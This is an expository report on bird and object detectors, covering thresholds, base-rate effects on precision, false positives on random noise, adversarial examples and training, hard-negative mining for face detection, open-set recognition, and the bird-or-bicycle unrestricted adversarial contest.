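# Detecting whether an object is present: adversarial robustness and false positives on random noise

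## What a detector decides and how it can be wrong

An object detector is a computer model that determines whether an input contains one particular kind of object, such as whether an image contains a bird. Ecologists run such models over millions of photographs from automatic cameras, and engineers have built one into a system that stops a wind turbine when a red kite flies too close. Detectors work best on photographs that resemble their training data, and much worse on images that someone has chosen or altered to make them fail. They also report objects in images of pure random noise, even though nobody designed the noise to fool them.

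Much of the research on deliberate attacks, known as adversarial robustness, concerns models that choose between named kinds of object. The simplest is a two-class classifier, which decides, for example, whether an image shows a bird or a bicycle. A bird detector must correctly answer "absent" for every image without a bird, and nobody has a way to draw a fair sample of those images, so detection is not necessarily easier even though it involves only one kind of object.

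Computer-vision researchers also use "detection" more narrowly. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge*, which describes an object-recognition contest, distinguishes classification, which is deciding whether an image contains an X, from detection, which is finding where the X's are. In this report, "detector" means a model that does the first task. Some of the models below also draw boxes around objects, and such a model counts as reporting a bird when at least one of its bird boxes scores high enough.

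### Score, threshold and the two errors

A detector computes a score $s(x)$, often between 0 and 1, from the input $x$. Its users pick a threshold $t$, and the detector reports "present" when $s(x) \geq t$ and "absent" otherwise. Training fixes the scoring function, but users can change the threshold without retraining.

A detector can report a bird that isn't there (a false positive) or fail to report one that is (a miss). The false-positive rate is the share of inputs without a bird that score at or above $t$, and the miss rate is the share of inputs with a bird that score below $t$. As $t$ rises, the false-positive rate falls or stays the same, while the miss rate rises or stays the same. If some images without birds score higher than some images with birds, no threshold eliminates both errors.

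*BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring* (Fairbairn, Burmeister and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, using sound instead of images. The researchers ran BirdNET, a model that recognises bird species in recordings, on 15.5 hours of sound from a rooftop in Munich, in which two experts had identified 23 species. With a threshold of 0.8, BirdNET missed five of these species and reported two that the experts had not listed, though a second listen confirmed that one of the two, a song thrush, was there. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 cut the missed species to two but added nine false ones. At the default threshold of 0.1, with another setting also changed, BirdNET missed no species but listed 70 that the experts had not found.

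The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that the score is the true probability that a bird is present, and that a false positive has loss $C_F$ and a miss has loss $C_M$. The threshold with the lowest expected loss is then $t = C_F/(C_F + C_M)$. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, this threshold is 0.01. Ecologists have chosen very different thresholds for MegaDetector, a widely used model that finds animals in photographs from camera traps, which are automatic cameras triggered by movement. In *Camera traps unable to determine whether plasticine models of caterpillars reliably measure bird predation*, Schillé, Plat and colleagues (2025) set the threshold to 0.01 because the model had found every bird at that value in an earlier test. *A Machine Learning Application to Camera‐Traps* describes a project that set it to 0.8 to reduce false positives.

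Real scores are seldom true probabilities, and a given threshold does not mean the same thing for different models. *Developing custom computer vision models with Njobvu‐AI* compares MegaDetector with a custom model the researchers trained on photographs from a wildlife reserve in Malawi. At a threshold of 0.25, the custom model reported animals in 239,609 test images and was right in 49% of them. MegaDetector reported animals in 124,926 and was right in 92%, but it missed 2,495 animals, while the custom model missed 1,189. Most of both models' false positives were branches, other vegetation or rocks. The researchers think the custom model's weakness probably comes from its training set, where only 968 of 33,664 images were empty.

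### Why rare objects make false positives costly

Error rates alone do not tell a user how far to trust a report of a bird. That also depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that contain one. Take a camera for which one frame in 10,000 holds a bird, and a detector that finds 99% of birds and wrongly fires on 0.1% of the other frames. Over a million frames it gives:

| | Bird in frame | No bird in frame | Total |
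|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports "present" | 99 | about 1,000 | about 1,099 |
| Detector reports "absent" | 1 | about 998,900 | about 998,901 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 reports are real birds, or 9%. This share is the detector's precision. With base rate $\pi$, hit rate $h$ (one minus the miss rate) and false-positive rate $f$, it is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When $\pi$ is small, the share of reports that are right depends mainly on $f$. Eliminating misses would add only one bird to the 99 detected. To make half of the reports right, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate tenfold, to about 0.01%. For nine reports in ten to be right, the detector could fire on only about one in 91,000 frames without a bird. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because this detector is wrong on about 1,001 of the million frames, while a program that always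 outputs "absent" is wrong on only 100.

The argument is old in computer security, where break-ins are rare among many harmless events. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the problem persisted, with most machine-learning systems raising false alarms on roughly one in a hundred harmless events. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) applies the same reasoning to models that look for rare damage in pictures of structures. People expect a positive result from a seemingly accurate system to be probably correct, forgetting how rare the damage is.

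This is easy to overlook because researchers often summarise a detector by its ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. Neither rate depends on $\pi$, so the curve is the same whether birds are common or very rare. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites earlier work for the point that precision, unlike ROC summaries, changes with the base rate.

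The turbine system shows how much the share of reported birds that are real depends on how common birds are. In *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky*, Klar, Gifary and colleagues (2025) tested the system's image classifier on small crops from sky photographs, with equal numbers of kites, other birds, aircraft and everything else. Of all the crops, 1.1% were false positives and 0.7% were misses. Since half of the crops held birds, the false-positive rate was about 2.2% and the miss rate about 1.4%, and almost 98% of the reported birds were real. If only one crop in 10,000 held a bird and the two rates stayed the same, fewer than one report in 200 would be real. The working system should do much better than that, because an earlier stage selects the crops and a later one follows each object over several frames. But users can't assume that 98% of its reports will be real, because that figure comes from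 a test set in which half the crops held birds.

In the plasticine-caterpillar study by Schillé and colleagues, cameras took 148,157 images, and MegaDetector flagged 37,495 of them at a threshold of 0.01. The researchers checked the flagged images by eye and kept 146, about one in 257, that showed birds foraging on or around the branches of interest. Some of the other flagged images were correct detections, because MegaDetector looks for any animal and the cameras also caught rodents and a squirrel. Someone looking for birds still has to sort through those images, just as they would false positives.

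A false-positive rate also depends on which birdless images the testers used. Klar and colleagues tested near an airfield, and their false-positive rate rose significantly when they included images of paragliders, which can look like birds in silhouette. The 0.1% in the example above therefore holds only for one camera and its usual views. It would change if the camera moved, and it could change far more if somebody chose the frames deliberately.

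### Random inputs and chosen inputs

All the error rates so far are averages over inputs drawn at random from some source, such as the frames of one camera. Worst-case error depends on whether someone searching a set of allowed inputs can find one that causes a mistake. A detector that fails on one frame in a billion has a very low average error rate, but it still fails in the worst case if an attacker can find that frame.

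An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake. The attacker usually starts from an input that the model gets right. A bounded adversary may change it only by a limited amount, for example by at most $\epsilon$ at each pixel, which is too little to alter what the picture shows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick way to find such changes. The attacker computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that does. They tested this on a neural network that misreads about 1% of ordinary handwritten digits. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$, people could still read the digits easily, but the network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

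Random changes of the same size do far less harm. To see why, suppose the score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of typical size $m$. An attacker who changes each pixel by $\epsilon$, matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, because all the small effects add up. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The digit images have 784 pixels, so the attacker's change shifts the score about 28 times as far as a random one. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, the factor is nearly 400. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks behave enough like weighted sums for the attack to work.

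An unrestricted adversary may submit any input whose right answer is clear to people, not just an altered version of a given image. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest for models that tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any picture that every human judge agreed plainly showed one or the other, and a single confident error was enough to defeat a model. Brown and colleagues point out that protection against small changes to pixels does not protect a model against small rotations of the whole image. They also estimated how few images an adversary can reach when limited to small pixel changes. A typical limit leaves each pixel about 32 of its 256 possible values, or an eighth. Those eighths multiply over the 52,441 pixels of an image, so the images reachable from all 40,152 test images together are still a vanishingly small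 fraction of all possible images. Most of the rest are meaningless to people, so they matter little for the contest, but they matter a great deal for a detector that should answer "absent" to them.

The usual defence is adversarial training: the developers search for inputs that cause mistakes and train the model on them with the right answers attached. Against a bounded adversary the aim is to find model parameters $\theta$ that minimise

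$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \leq \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

where $y$ is the right answer, $\delta$ is the change to the image and $J$ measures the error. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice an attack stands in for it. Goodfellow and colleagues used their one-step method and gave equal weight to clean and attacked digits, renewing the attacks as the network changed. Errors on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This is a large gain, though it is a gain against the attack that the network had trained on, and a more thorough search might well have found more mistakes.

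### Noise images and noisy photographs

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried training on random noise instead of the attack. They trained one network on digits with $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ added at random to each pixel, and another on digits with random values between those limits added. The two networks still got 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked digits wrong, nearly the same as with no defence.

Those training images were the digit equivalent of noisy photographs. A noisy photograph is a photograph with random values added to its pixels. A noise image consists of random pixel values and nothing else. People often speak of "noise" in both cases, but the right answers differ. A photograph of a bird with some grain added is still a photograph of a bird, and the detector should report "present". For a noise image the right answer is always "absent", so the only possible error is a false positive.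 (Neither is a fooling image, a meaningless pattern that someone has optimised until a model confidently reports an object in it.)

In a separate experiment in the same paper, the researchers fed 10,000 noise images to a network trained to recognize digits and counted an error whenever it gave any digit a probability above one half. The error rate was 98.35%. That network had to divide its probability among the ten digits and had no "none of these" option. When the researchers gave each digit its own independent score, which is closer to running ten detectors side by side, the error rate was still 68%.

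Results about noisy photographs do not carry over to images of pure noise, or the reverse. A photograph with mild noise added lies close to the original, within reach of a bounded adversary, while an image of pure noise lies far from any photograph. A detector could give the same answer under every permitted change to every photograph in its test set and still report a bird in an image of pure noise.

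## Absence of an object as a class

The absent class of a bird detector consists of every input that does not show a bird. If $X$ is the set of all images of a given size and $P$ is the set of those that show a bird, the absent class is $X \setminus P$. It includes photographs of bicycles, chairs and empty sky, as well as blank images, noise images, scanned text and countless pictures that nobody has ever made.

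This definition only mentions what the images lack, so members of the absent class need have nothing else in common. Birds vary, but they share enough that a new photograph of one can be expected to resemble some of the photographs in a collection of a few thousand. A new birdless image may not resemble any of the birdless images already collected. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues) cites a remark by Zhou and Huang, modelled on Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families, that the positives all resemble one another while every negative differs from the class "in its own way".

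The absent class is also enormous. There are $256^{400}$, or about $10^{963}$, possible greyscale images of 20 by 20 pixels with 256 brightness levels per pixel. Almost all of them look like noise to a person, but the images without birds in a training set are nearly always photographs.

Blank images and noise images clearly contain no bird, but other images are harder to label. Developers have to decide whether a painting of a bird counts as a bird, and people may disagree about a distant speck in the sky.

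### The right answer under three tasks

The table gives the right answer for five inputs when a model has to choose between two classes, when it may also abstain (give no answer), and when it has to report whether a bird is present.

| Input | "Bird" or "bicycle", forced choice | "Bird" or "bicycle", with abstention | Presence or absence of a bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | "bird" | "bird" | "present" |
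| Bicycle | "bicycle" | "bicycle" | "absent" |
| Chair | no right answer | no right answer, but the model may abstain | "absent" |
| Blank image | no right answer | no right answer, but the model may abstain | "absent" |
| Noise image | no right answer | no right answer, but the model may abstain | "absent" |

Whether an image contains a bird has a right answer even when the image shows a chair or random noise. A classifier that must choose between bird and bicycle has no right answer for a chair, and neither choice shows how well it separates birds from bicycles. Its testers can reasonably leave chairs out, as Brown and colleagues did when they limited their contest to images that plainly showed a bird or a bicycle. That reason doesn't apply to testers of a bird detector, because the correct answer for both chairs and noise is that no bird is present.

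A classifier can avoid a wrong answer about the chair by abstaining, but abstaining isn't a right answer either. If the rules required the model to abstain on everything that is neither a bird nor a bicycle, abstaining would become the right answer for a third class. The developers would then have the same problem as with the detector, because this class too would be defined only by what its members lack.

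Many models that can abstain do not have a class for the absence of an object. Scheirer and colleagues describe a form of classification in which the model gives no answer when its two possible answers are about equally likely. This helps with a blurred photograph that could show either object, but not with a noise image that happens to score strongly as a bicycle, because the model then assigns "bicycle" a much higher probability than the other answer.

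### Collecting non-faces for a face detector

In *Neural Network-Based Face Detection*, Rowley, Baluja and Kanade (1998) trained neural networks to decide whether a 20-by-20-pixel greyscale window contained an upright, front-facing face. They contrasted this task, where the classes are images with faces and images without them, with face recognition, where the classes are the faces of different people. They wrote that a representative sample of faces is easy to get, but a representative sample of images without faces is much harder.

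They gathered nearly 1,050 examples of faces and lined up the eyes, noses and mouths. They then made 15 slightly rotated, shifted, resized or mirrored versions of each, which gave them about 16,000 training examples.

Non-faces were difficult for the opposite reason, because almost any image would do. To find faces of any size, the system examined a window at every position in an image, then shrank the image by a factor of 1.2 and repeated the process. A mere 120 photographs of scenery contained 146,212,178 windows, none of them showing a face. Instead of training on all of these, the researchers chose the non-faces during training:

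1. Create 1,000 random images and label them as non-faces.
2. Train the network to output 1 for faces and −1 for non-faces.
3. Run the network on a photograph of scenery without faces, and collect every window for which the output is above zero. All of these are false positives.
4. Pick up to 250 of them at random, add them to the training set as non-faces, and go back to step 2, continuing from the current network.

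*Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, specifies that the 1,000 starting images had random pixel intensities, so they were noise. The windows added in step 4 are hard negatives, which are object-free inputs that the current detector wrongly accepts and that are then used as training examples. A typical run kept about 8,000 of them, roughly one in 18,000 of the available windows.

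Rowley and colleagues tested the system on 130 other images, including newspaper pictures, scanned photographs and stills from television. The images contained 507 faces, and the system had to examine 83,099,211 windows. Single networks found between 90.9% and 92.1% of the faces and made between 738 and 945 false detections. Each network made only about one false detection per 100,000 windows, but there was only about one face per 164,000 windows, so false detections outnumbered faces. The camera that rarely sees a bird has the same base-rate problem, but here it arises within single pictures.

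The researchers removed most of these errors in two ways. A real face was usually detected in several neighbouring windows, while false detections were less consistent, so the researchers discarded detections with too few others nearby. They also combined the outputs of two networks. Their preferred version, System 11, found 86.2% of the faces with one false positive per 3,613,009 windows, or 23 in the whole test. A stricter combination, System 10, produced two false positives but found 77.9% of the faces.

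Combining networks worked because they made different errors. Each network started from different random weights and noise images, processed the scenery in a different order and collected its own false positives. The networks still detected roughly the same faces, but they rarely produced the same false positive. One would expect this if faces have much in common and non-faces do not. Different networks learn similar things about faces from the examples, while the scenery that a network still misclassifies depends largely on chance details of its training.

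### Why noise could start the process but not finish it

The network needs some non-faces at the start, since a network trained only on faces could get every example right by always outputting 1. Noise images are convenient because they are easy to generate, don't need to be labeled by hand, and have a negligible chance of showing a face.

Noise images are also very easy to tell apart from faces, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness in a face but are unrelated in noise. A network could therefore classify all the faces and all 1,000 noise images correctly by accepting any fairly smooth window. It would also accept walls, clouds and hillsides, and no example in its training set would penalize this. Running the network on scenery reveals these mistakes and supplies the examples needed to correct them.

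Adding more noise images would hardly have helped. If every pixel is random and independent, the chance of producing something like a cloud, let alone a face, is negligible. Once the network reliably rejects noise, further noise images produce almost no errors for it to learn from.

The trained networks relied on facial features, a much more specific cue than smoothness. Rowley and colleagues replaced small blocks of the test windows with random noise, one block at a time, to find which parts mattered most. Errors rose most when the noise covered the eyes, followed by the nose and then the mouth.

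Sung and Poggio (1994) introduced the method of collecting false positives in *Example Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection*, calling it a "boot-strap" strategy. They pictured each window as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, where faces occupy some region. Patterns that look like faces in isolation, such as certain arrangements of shadows, lie along the edges of that region. These near misses help a model learn where the region ends, but a noise image is usually too far away to help.

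Sung and Poggio started with a small set of non-faces, ran the detector on a series of pictures, added the windows that it wrongly accepted and trained it again. They ended up with 43,166 non-faces and 4,150 faces. (They called the pictures "random images", but these seem to have been ordinary pictures, not random pixels.)

They also measured how much the near misses helped. Their detector compared each window with six clusters of typical faces and six clusters of near misses, then passed the distances to a small neural network. On 23 images containing 149 faces, it found 79.9% of the faces with 5 false positives. With twelve clusters of faces and none of near misses, it found 69.6% with 74 false positives. Both versions had twelve clusters, so the improvement did not come simply from a larger model.

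Sung and Poggio claimed that such a system could become "arbitrarily robust" with more and more varied examples, because developers can retrain it on whatever it gets wrong. But they can only retrain it on mistakes that somebody finds. Rowley and colleagues searched for mistakes in scenery, so those were the mistakes their loop corrected. The 1,000 noise images stayed in the training set, but the loop never tested the retrained network on new ones. The rate of one false positive per 3.6 million windows likewise describes pictures like those in the test and gives little information about the rest of the absent class.

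### Related problems

Several other research problems involve inputs that a model should reject. They differ mainly in what training data the developers have and in what counts as an error.

| Problem | Training data | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence or absence | Inputs with the object and a selection without it | "Present" without the object, or "absent" with it |
| One-class classification | Only inputs from the class of interest | Accepting an input from outside the class, or rejecting one from inside it |
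| Open-set recognition | Examples of the known classes, but none of the unknown classes that appear in testing | Giving an unknown input a known label, rejecting a known one, or confusing two known classes |
| Anomaly detection | Mostly normal data, often without labels | Missing something abnormal, or flagging something normal |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Data from the distribution a model was trained on, sometimes with examples from elsewhere | Accepting an input from a different distribution, or flagging one from the original distribution |

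One-class classification has the same goal as detection but needs no sample of the absent class. A common method, the one-class support vector machine, fits a boundary between most of the positive examples and the origin of the feature space, which stands in for the missing second class. Scheirer and colleagues report that the results depend heavily on the settings, and that the boundary often fits the training examples so tightly that the model fails to recognise new members of the class. The method also doesn't use near misses, which made a large difference in Sung and Poggio's experiment.

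#### Open-set recognition and open space risk

In open-set recognition, a model has to recognise some known classes and reject inputs from classes that were missing from its training. Scheirer and colleagues treat detection as a special case with one class of interest, at least when developers know little about what else might turn up. They express how open a problem is as

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}.$$

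A bird detector has one target class. If its developers train it on ten classes and 1,000 appear in use, the openness is about 86%, and it approaches 100% as the number of classes in use grows. The formula requires counting the classes, but the absent class does not divide into a definite number of them.

Their other measure, open space risk, does not require counting classes. Let $f(x) = 1$ when the model accepts an input $x$ as a member of the class of interest, and $f(x) = 0$ otherwise. Let $O$ be the open space, the region far from known data, and let $S_O$ be a large ball that contains both $O$ and all the positive training examples. The open space risk is

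$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}.$$

This is the share of the accepted volume that lies far from known data. A value near 1 means the model accepts a large region where it has seen no examples.

A linear classifier, which accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary, does very badly on this measure. Suppose the training data lie within a ball of radius $r$, the open space extends from there to a radius $R$, and the boundary passes through the centre. The risk is then $1 - (r/R)^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With one dimension for each pixel of a 20 by 20 window, $d$ is 400. Even if $R$ is just 10% larger than $r$, about $3 \times 10^{-17}$ of the accepted volume lies within radius $r$, and the rest is open space.

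Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as finding the $f$ that minimises

$$R_O(f) + \lambda R_E(f),$$

where $R_E$ measures the errors on the training data and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. Ordinary training has no $R_O$ term, so a model pays no penalty for accepting regions far from all its examples.

Open space differs from the absent class, however. Scheirer and colleagues considered defining open space as everything outside the class of interest, but identifying that region would require already having solved the recognition problem. They used distance from known data instead, but a photograph of an unusual bird may lie far from every training example, and a photograph of a wooden decoy duck may lie very close to photographs of real ducks. A low risk means only that open space makes up a small share of the accepted volume, and an attacker needs just one accepted input,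 wherever it lies. Scheirer and colleagues present the formula as one possible definition, and it ignores how often different inputs occur and how serious each error is.

Later researchers applied these ideas to deep neural networks. Bendale (2016) describes OpenMax, a layer that estimates the probability that an input belongs to an unknown class, and reports that it greatly reduced a network's obvious errors. Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) survey the field in *Learning and the Unknown* and judge its techniques still insufficient for unknown inputs, especially in deep networks.

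#### Unusual inputs and absent objects

Anomaly detection and out-of-distribution detection test whether an input is unusual, not whether it contains a bird. For an anomaly detector trained on ordinary frames from a camera in a forest where birds seldom appear, an empty frame is normal and a bird may well be an anomaly. A noise image is also an anomaly, so this detector should flag both the bird and the noise, while a bird detector should report "present" for the bird and "absent" for the noise.

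Out-of-distribution detection compares an input with the data that a model was trained on. If developers trained a bird detector on daylight photographs, including many of empty forest, a new daylight photograph of empty forest is in-distribution and the right answer is "absent". A thermal image of an owl is out-of-distribution, but the right answer is "present". A detector that rejected every out-of-distribution input would no longer report birds in noise images, but it would also miss the owl.

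## Why presence or absence is harder to make robust than a choice between two classes

Brown and colleagues designed a contest in which models must tell birds from bicycles. A bird detector that was right about every clear image would win without further training. A model that won could still report birds in pictures of chairs, clouds or random noise, because its answers to such images don't count. Detecting birds is therefore at least as hard as winning the contest. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures how much harder it is in practice.

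### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues wanted models that never make a confident mistake, even when an attacker chooses the image. Under their proposed rules, defenders would submit models that answered "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". To qualify, a model had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle photographs. It could abstain on the rest, and on any number of the attackers' images.

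*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers would receive the full code and trained weights of each model. They could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, and the paper suggested new photographs, 3D renderings, edited composites and the output of generative models. At least three people would label each picture. A model would lose if they all agreed that a picture plainly showed a bird and the model classified it as a bicycle, or the reverse. The first model to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

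Other researchers use "unrestricted" more narrowly. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate unrestricted attacks, notes that the literature uses the term imprecisely. Its definition covers only images derived from a reference image, while the contest also allowed entirely new ones. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate event with a similar name, for attacks on models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

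Brown and colleagues gave three reasons for choosing birds and bicycles, none of which involved a comparison with detection. People can reliably label any image they are shown, existing models can get a perfect score on ordinary test photographs, and a hand-written program could not easily do the job. They included the last reason because they wanted to study machine learning. If a hand-written program could solve the task, they expected the best entries to be borderline cases under whatever definition of machine learning the rules used.

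Brown and Olsson explained that the organisers wanted to make the challenge as easy as possible for defenders, so they would discard ambiguous images, such as a bird riding a bicycle, and images that do not obviously show either object, such as an aerial view of a park or random noise.

### The warm-up and what came after it

Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. The first, SPSA, made small pixel changes to 1,000 images, using trial changes to estimate how the model's output responds. The second searched through rotations and shifts of 1,000 images. The third, the Boundary attack, produced 100 images by moving along the border between the model's two answers.

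The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists the accuracy of the leading models:

| Model | Ordinary photographs | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network, trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Undefended network, trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 (January 2019) | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
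| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are for 80% coverage, which normally means accuracy on the 80% of images a model is most confident about. Even so, an undefended network that made no mistakes on ordinary photographs correctly classified fewer than one in twenty of the images with small pixel changes.

Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the entry with the perfect score. According to *Unrestricted Adversarial Challenge*, the notes that accompany its code, they took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it adversarially on birds and bicycles. The ImageNet training used a method that Qin, Martens and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. The method makes the network's error change almost linearly near each training image. Qin and colleagues also point out that models trained against weak attacks withstand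 those attacks but fail against stronger ones.

A perfect score in the warm-up therefore gives little assurance about an attacker who isn't limited to the warm-up's attacks. Brown and colleagues showed this with a defence that completely stopped both pixel attacks but was no better at recognising birds. It added random noise to each image and rounded the model's outputs to 0 or 1. The noise kept shifting the border between the answers, so the Boundary attack could not follow it. The rounding hid the small changes in output that SPSA needs to measure.

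In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The contest seems never to have opened, so nobody knows whether any of the models would have lasted 90 days. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates the last change to the contest's code to 17 September 2020, and a December 2025 listing for Brown and colleagues' repository shows the same date.

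The contest may well have been too hard for all of them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that even robustness to small, bounded changes remains largely unsolved. Although detection is harder, choosing between two classes is not necessarily easy.

### Turning a detector into a contest winner

Let $B$ be the set of images that the judges would accept as birds, and $C$ the set they would accept as bicycles. Suppose that a detector $D$ gives the right answer for every image in which the presence or absence of a bird is clear. Define a two-class classifier $K$ by

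$$K(x) = \begin{cases} \text{"bird"} & \text{if } D(x) = \text{"present"} \\ \text{"bicycle"} & \text{if } D(x) = \text{"absent"}. \end{cases}$$

Every image in $B$ clearly contains a bird, so $D$ outputs "present" and $K$ correctly answers "bird". The judges accept an image into $C$ only if they are sure it contains no bird, so $D$ outputs "absent" and $K$ correctly answers "bicycle". Since $K$ never makes a mistake or has to abstain, no attacker can beat it.

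A similar comparison holds for imperfect detectors. If $E_D$ is the set of clear images that $D$ gets wrong, then the set that $K$ gets wrong in the contest is

$$E_K = E_D \cap (B \cup C).$$

Any picture that defeats $K$ also defeats $D$. The detector may make further mistakes, on chairs for example, that do not count against $K$.

However, a model that wins the contest may not work as a detector. Suppose we change a winning model's answers only for images outside $B$ and $C$, so that it answers "bird" for every chair, cloud and noise image. It still wins, because the judges would discard all those images. But if its developers use it as a detector, treating "bird" as "present" and its other answers as "absent", it gives a false positive on every one of those images. It may also miss birds, since the contest rules allowed it to abstain on a fifth of the ordinary photographs and on anything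 an attacker submitted.

The proof does not show how large the difference is. A real contest winner might have learned enough about what birds look like to reject chairs, even though the rules did not require it to. The methods used to train a winner might also produce a robust detector if the developers simply added more images without birds. Whether the extra requirement is hard to meet depends on how models learn, so answering that question requires a different kind of argument.

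### Why the extra images probably make the task harder

The argument has three premises:

1. Any input that clearly has no bird in it is a legitimate attack on a bird detector.
2. The training examples represent only a small part of those inputs.
3. An attacker needs only one input that the detector wrongly accepts.

If all three are true, a detector has to be right about a huge set of inputs, most of them unlike anything in its training data, and one failure is enough to defeat it. An attacker is therefore likely, but not certain, to be able to find a false positive.

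#### Attacks that start from any image

Attackers can succeed far more often when they can start from any image. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) attacked 11 neural networks trained on three collections of images. Most earlier attacks had altered images from the network's own training or test data. These attacks instead started from out-of-distribution images, taken from other collections, and changed them until the network assigned them to a class the attacker chose. Against networks trained to resist adversarial examples, this worked up to four times as often as starting from ordinary test images.

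In one set of examples, a network trained on ten classes of small photographs gave unaltered out-of-distribution images an average confidence of 0.53. After the attack, it labelled them all "cat" with a confidence of 1.00. Programs that try to recognise out-of-distribution images caught close to 85% of the unaltered images but missed up to 99.8% of the altered ones.

The attacked networks had to choose among their known classes, with no option to answer "absent". A cat detector would have that option, and its developers would normally train it on many images without cats. Sehwag and colleagues found that including a small number of altered images from outside the known classes in robust training made networks more robust, even against images from collections left out of the training. So a detector's developers may not need to find every kind of image without the object.

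#### How much of the image space training can cover

Brown and colleagues' estimate of how few images a bounded adversary can reach allowed changes of up to 16 to each pixel value. Written out for 40,152 test images of 52,441 pixels each, the upper bound on the reachable share is

$$\frac{40{,}152 \times 32^{52{,}441}}{256^{52{,}441}} = 40{,}152 \times 8^{-52{,}441} \approx 10^{-47{,}354}.$$

Their paper gives the result as $10^{-4494}$, which does not follow from the formula. The formula also treats each pixel as a single number, although colour images have three per pixel, and it counts 32 possible values for a change of up to 16 in either direction, when there are 33. Correcting these details changes the exponent, but the share remains extremely small.

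The calculation shows that robustness near the test images gives no direct evidence about almost all other images. It does not show that a detector gets those images wrong, or that detection is harder than choosing between two classes. By the same formula, one bird photograph has about $10^{78,932}$ versions within the limit, and nearly all of them still show the bird. No training set covers those versions either, but adversarial training can make a model much more reliable on them.

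A model can also be right about a vast number of images without having seen them. For example, a few lines of code can check whether every pixel in an image has the same colour. The absent class then includes nearly all possible images, and the program is right about all of them. The size of the absent class matters for birds because nobody can write an equally exact rule for what a bird looks like. The model has to learn a rule from examples, and many different rules fit the same examples.

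*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem mathematically, and one of its simplest cases is an unknown interval on a line. Suppose the training examples show that 3, 4 and 5 lie inside the interval while 1 and 8 lie outside it. Because the rule must be an interval, 1,000 must also lie outside, even though there are no examples nearby. But the examples don't determine where the interval begins between 1 and 3, or where it ends between 5 and 8, so a model can guarantee no mistakes only by abstaining in those gaps. For birds, developers do not know a comparably simple form for the rule, so they cannot be sure about distant inputs either.

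#### One mistake is enough

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a worst-case standard is demanding because an attacker who finds a single input that a model gets wrong can submit it repeatedly, pushing the model's error rate on the inputs it receives as high as the attacker likes. Allowing the model to abstain makes guarantees possible, but their method also needs to see the unlabeled test inputs before it decides where to abstain.

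Their guarantee has the form

$$\text{err}_Q + \text{rej}_P \leq \epsilon,$$

with high probability. Here $\text{err}_Q$ is the rate of wrong answers on the test inputs, which may come from any source $Q$, and $\text{rej}_P$ is the rate of abstention on inputs like the training data. The formula puts no limit on how often the model abstains on the test inputs, since these may be nothing like what it trained on. The contest's rules have a similar structure. Models had to answer for most ordinary photographs, but they could abstain on every image from an attacker. A detector that must answer "present" or "absent" for every input does not have that option.

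### Birds near the limit of presence

Some images have no clear answer even for people. The contest's labelling rules removed almost all of these. An image counted as a bird only if every judge was sure that it contained a bird and sure that it contained no bicycle, not even a toy or a drawing of one. The largest bird also had to:

- fill at least half of the image;
- lie completely inside the frame, with nothing covering any part of it;
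- be a real, live bird, not a painting, sculpture, toy or stuffed animal (a photorealistic rendering was acceptable).

The same rules applied to bicycles, so there was a wide gap between the classes. An attacker could gradually turn a picture of a bird into a picture of a bicycle, but the pictures in the middle would show neither object clearly, and the judges would discard them. A model could switch its answer anywhere in that range without losing.

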